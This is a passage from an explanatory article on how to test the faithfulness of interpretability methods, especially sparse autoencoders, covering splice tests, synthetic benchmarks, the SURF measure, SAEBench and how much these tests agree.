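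A large enough edit will always work, since replacing the whole activation with the one from another prompt also transfers the fact. Makelov and colleagues therefore use that full replacement as the standard and count how many features an edit has to change to match it. With their hand-built dictionaries, removing one feature and adding another gave the same prediction as the full replacement more than 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect, and some of these edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

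Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. Like zero ablation of a whole activation, it can also give later layers inputs they never normally receive. Replacing a feature with a plausible alternative, as in the California experiment, probably reduces this problem. But a successful replacement applies to only one prompt and doesn't rule out other features doing the same job.

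### Models with known answers

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model that nobody fully understands, but researchers can also use a model whose inner workings they know. One very small example is the Boolean network, whose weights people chose. A compiler can also turn a longer program into a network's weights. Other researchers train a model to keep a secret, such as the word "moon", and check whether explanations reveal it. This tests only whether an explainer can report one known fact, because the rest of the model remains unknown.

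A third option for SAEs is to make artificial activations from known features, as in the experiment where three of the four types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a larger and more realistic scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 features, since real SAEs presumably also have fewer features than the model they explain.

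Two SAE designs gave opposite results on reconstruction and on learning the true features. *Matryoshka* SAEs have to reconstruct the activation from a small first group of features, then from larger and larger groups, which encourages the first group to learn general concepts. They matched the true features best, despite explaining relatively little of the variance. *Matching Pursuit* SAEs choose features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. They reconstructed well but did not learn the true features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, features overlap by chance, and these SAEs used the overlaps to reduce their error.

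This benchmark has no later layers, so it can't include a splice test and instead compares the reconstruction with the truth. Models trained on board game moves allow both tests, because researchers know the state of the board at every move. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the Gated SAE design had higher loss recovered, the splice test's score, on such models, but an SAE trained with a gradually changing sparsity penalty captured the state of the board as well or better.

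The weakness of this approach is that an artificial model may be too simple. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE that fails when the activations really are sums of sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds might still fail there. Compiled networks may also be too simple, because training may produce much messier mechanisms than a compiler does.

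### Putting faithfulness on an absolute scale

Kumar and Ahuja object that KL divergence and spliced loss are useful for ranking explainers but don't tell anyone how faithful a single one is. Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, is for image models that people explain with concepts. Such an explanation lists how strongly an image shows each concept and how important the concept is to each possible answer. SURF simply multiplies and adds these numbers:

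ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁c₁ + αᵢ₂c₂ + … + αᵢₖcₖ

Here cₖ is the strength of the kth concept that the explanation gives for class i, αᵢₖ is its importance, and ŷᵢ is the predicted logit. The idea is that a person reading the explanation should be able to do roughly this calculation in their head. SURF then measures the average error in the logits, and also the error in the probabilities:

½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The second measure is the share of probability that ends up on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1.

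A splice test on the same explanation would not use the importance scores, because it would rebuild the activation from the concepts and pass it through the model's last layer. Kumar and Ahuja showed the consequences by deliberately damaging explanations. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the last layer's own weights, then randomised the importance scores, and finally randomised the concepts too. The table shows the error in the probabilities for SURF, a splice-style score, and a score that uses a trained network to rebuild the activation, as Yeh and colleagues did.

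| Explanation | SURF | Splice-style score | Score with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

The splice-style score detected random concepts but not random importance scores. On the third score, the entirely random explanation did far better than the perfect one. This strange result suggests that training sometimes went badly, but it also confirms the worry that a trained network can affect a score more than the explanation does.

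Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods on a model that recognises objects, with five concepts per class. An SAE had the lowest error in the probabilities, at 0.195. Another method, ICE, reproduced the model's top answer for 98.9% of images but put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

This conclusion is somewhat too strong. SURF gives errors in units that people can understand, but it doesn't specify how large an error a faithful explanation may have. Some of the methods also calculate importance as the sensitivity of the output to a concept, and nobody designed those numbers as weights in a sum. A bad score may therefore mean that a method's numbers don't add up to the output, even if the method found the right concepts.

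SURF works only at a model's last layer, where the output is a weighted sum, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem. But the error in the probabilities would be easy to report for an ordinary splice test on a language model. If a splice lowers the probability of "Austin" from 0.80 to 0.60 and spreads the difference over other tokens, the error is 0.20, which is easier to interpret than the same change in nats.

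### Batteries of tasks

An explainer might pass one test and fail another, so some researchers run many. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues used to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, has eight measures. Besides loss recovered, RAVEL and a test of how well a language model can describe the features, they include:

- *Sparse probing*, which asks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept such as the sentiment of a text.
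- *Absorption*, which looks for features with arbitrary gaps, such as one that is active on most words beginning with S but not on certain others, because more specific features have taken those over.
- *Spurious correlation removal*, in which a classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and removing the features for gender should cure it of the habit.
- *Targeted probe perturbation*, which checks that removing the features for one category harms the recognition of that category only.
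- *Unlearning*, which tries to suppress the model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures with 40 to 200 active features, although they had a worse trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered than two simpler designs. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved loss recovered for every design, but it worsened absorption and made most designs other than Matryoshka worse at removing spurious correlations. Choosing by the splice score would therefore have favored larger dictionaries and a design other than Matryoshka.

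A battery of tests can still miss a lot, because many of the tests need labelled examples and so cover only the few concepts for which people have collected them. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and different uses have different requirements.

The measures also have to be sound. Chanin audited six measures in current versions of SAEBench by rerunning them with different random seeds, comparing their scores with ground truth on synthetic activations where possible, and tracking the scores over training. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed more than one of these checks. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

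Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs came from these measures. There is still a case for the design without them, because it also did best on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, and it matched the known features best in the artificial data.

### How far the tests agree

Chanin also compared how the measures rank SAEs, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between measures was 0.44 for four SAEs with deliberately large differences, but only 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. The measures therefore agree somewhat about large differences but hardly at all about the small ones that researchers usually want to measure.

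Noise accounts for some of this. Chanin trained each Matryoshka variant three times, and only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Such scores are popular partly because they are consistent, but a consistent score can favour the wrong features, as Matching Pursuit SAEs show.

Some disagreements with the splice score are very large. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE on Qwen3-8B with a splice score (loss recovered) of 0.966 and a score of −0.386 for removing spurious correlations. Another, trained on a hundredth as much data, had a lower loss recovered, 0.923, but a much higher task score, 0.209. After Chanin's audit, this disagreement looks at least as much like a problem with the task, which tends to penalise training, as a problem with loss recovered. The disagreement on board games is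 better evidence against relying on loss recovered, because the other measure there uses the actual state of the board.

*MedSAE* (2025), which studies a model for medical images, provides some evidence in the other direction. SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have features that corresponded more closely to particular diagnostic classes, though the relationship weakened when very few features were active.

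No comparable study applies necessity tests, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing to the same explainers. In one case, the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, an interchange intervention and a necessity test gave opposite results. Such a disagreement is useful when the tests miss different kinds of error, as the tests in the next table do.

| Test | Question it answers | Ground truth needed? | Failures it misses |
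|---|---|---|---|
| Splice test | Does the reconstruction preserve the output? | No | False descriptions, different mechanisms |
| Necessity test | Is the error term useless by itself? | No | Unreadable or mixed-up features |
| Interchange intervention | Does the model respond to swaps as the algorithm would? | No, but it needs a proposed algorithm | Parasite features |
| Causal scrubbing | Can the parts called irrelevant change freely? | No, but it needs precise claims | Explanations that call too little irrelevant |
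| Single-feature change | Does the feature have the predicted effect? | No, but it needs a prediction | Other features with the same role |
| Model with known answers | Does the explainer find what is there? | Yes | Problems that occur only in real models |
| SURF | Do the stated concepts and weights add up to the output? | No | Wrong concept names, errors in earlier layers |
| SAEBench | How well do the features work on several tasks? | Labelled concepts for many tasks | Faults in concepts without labels |
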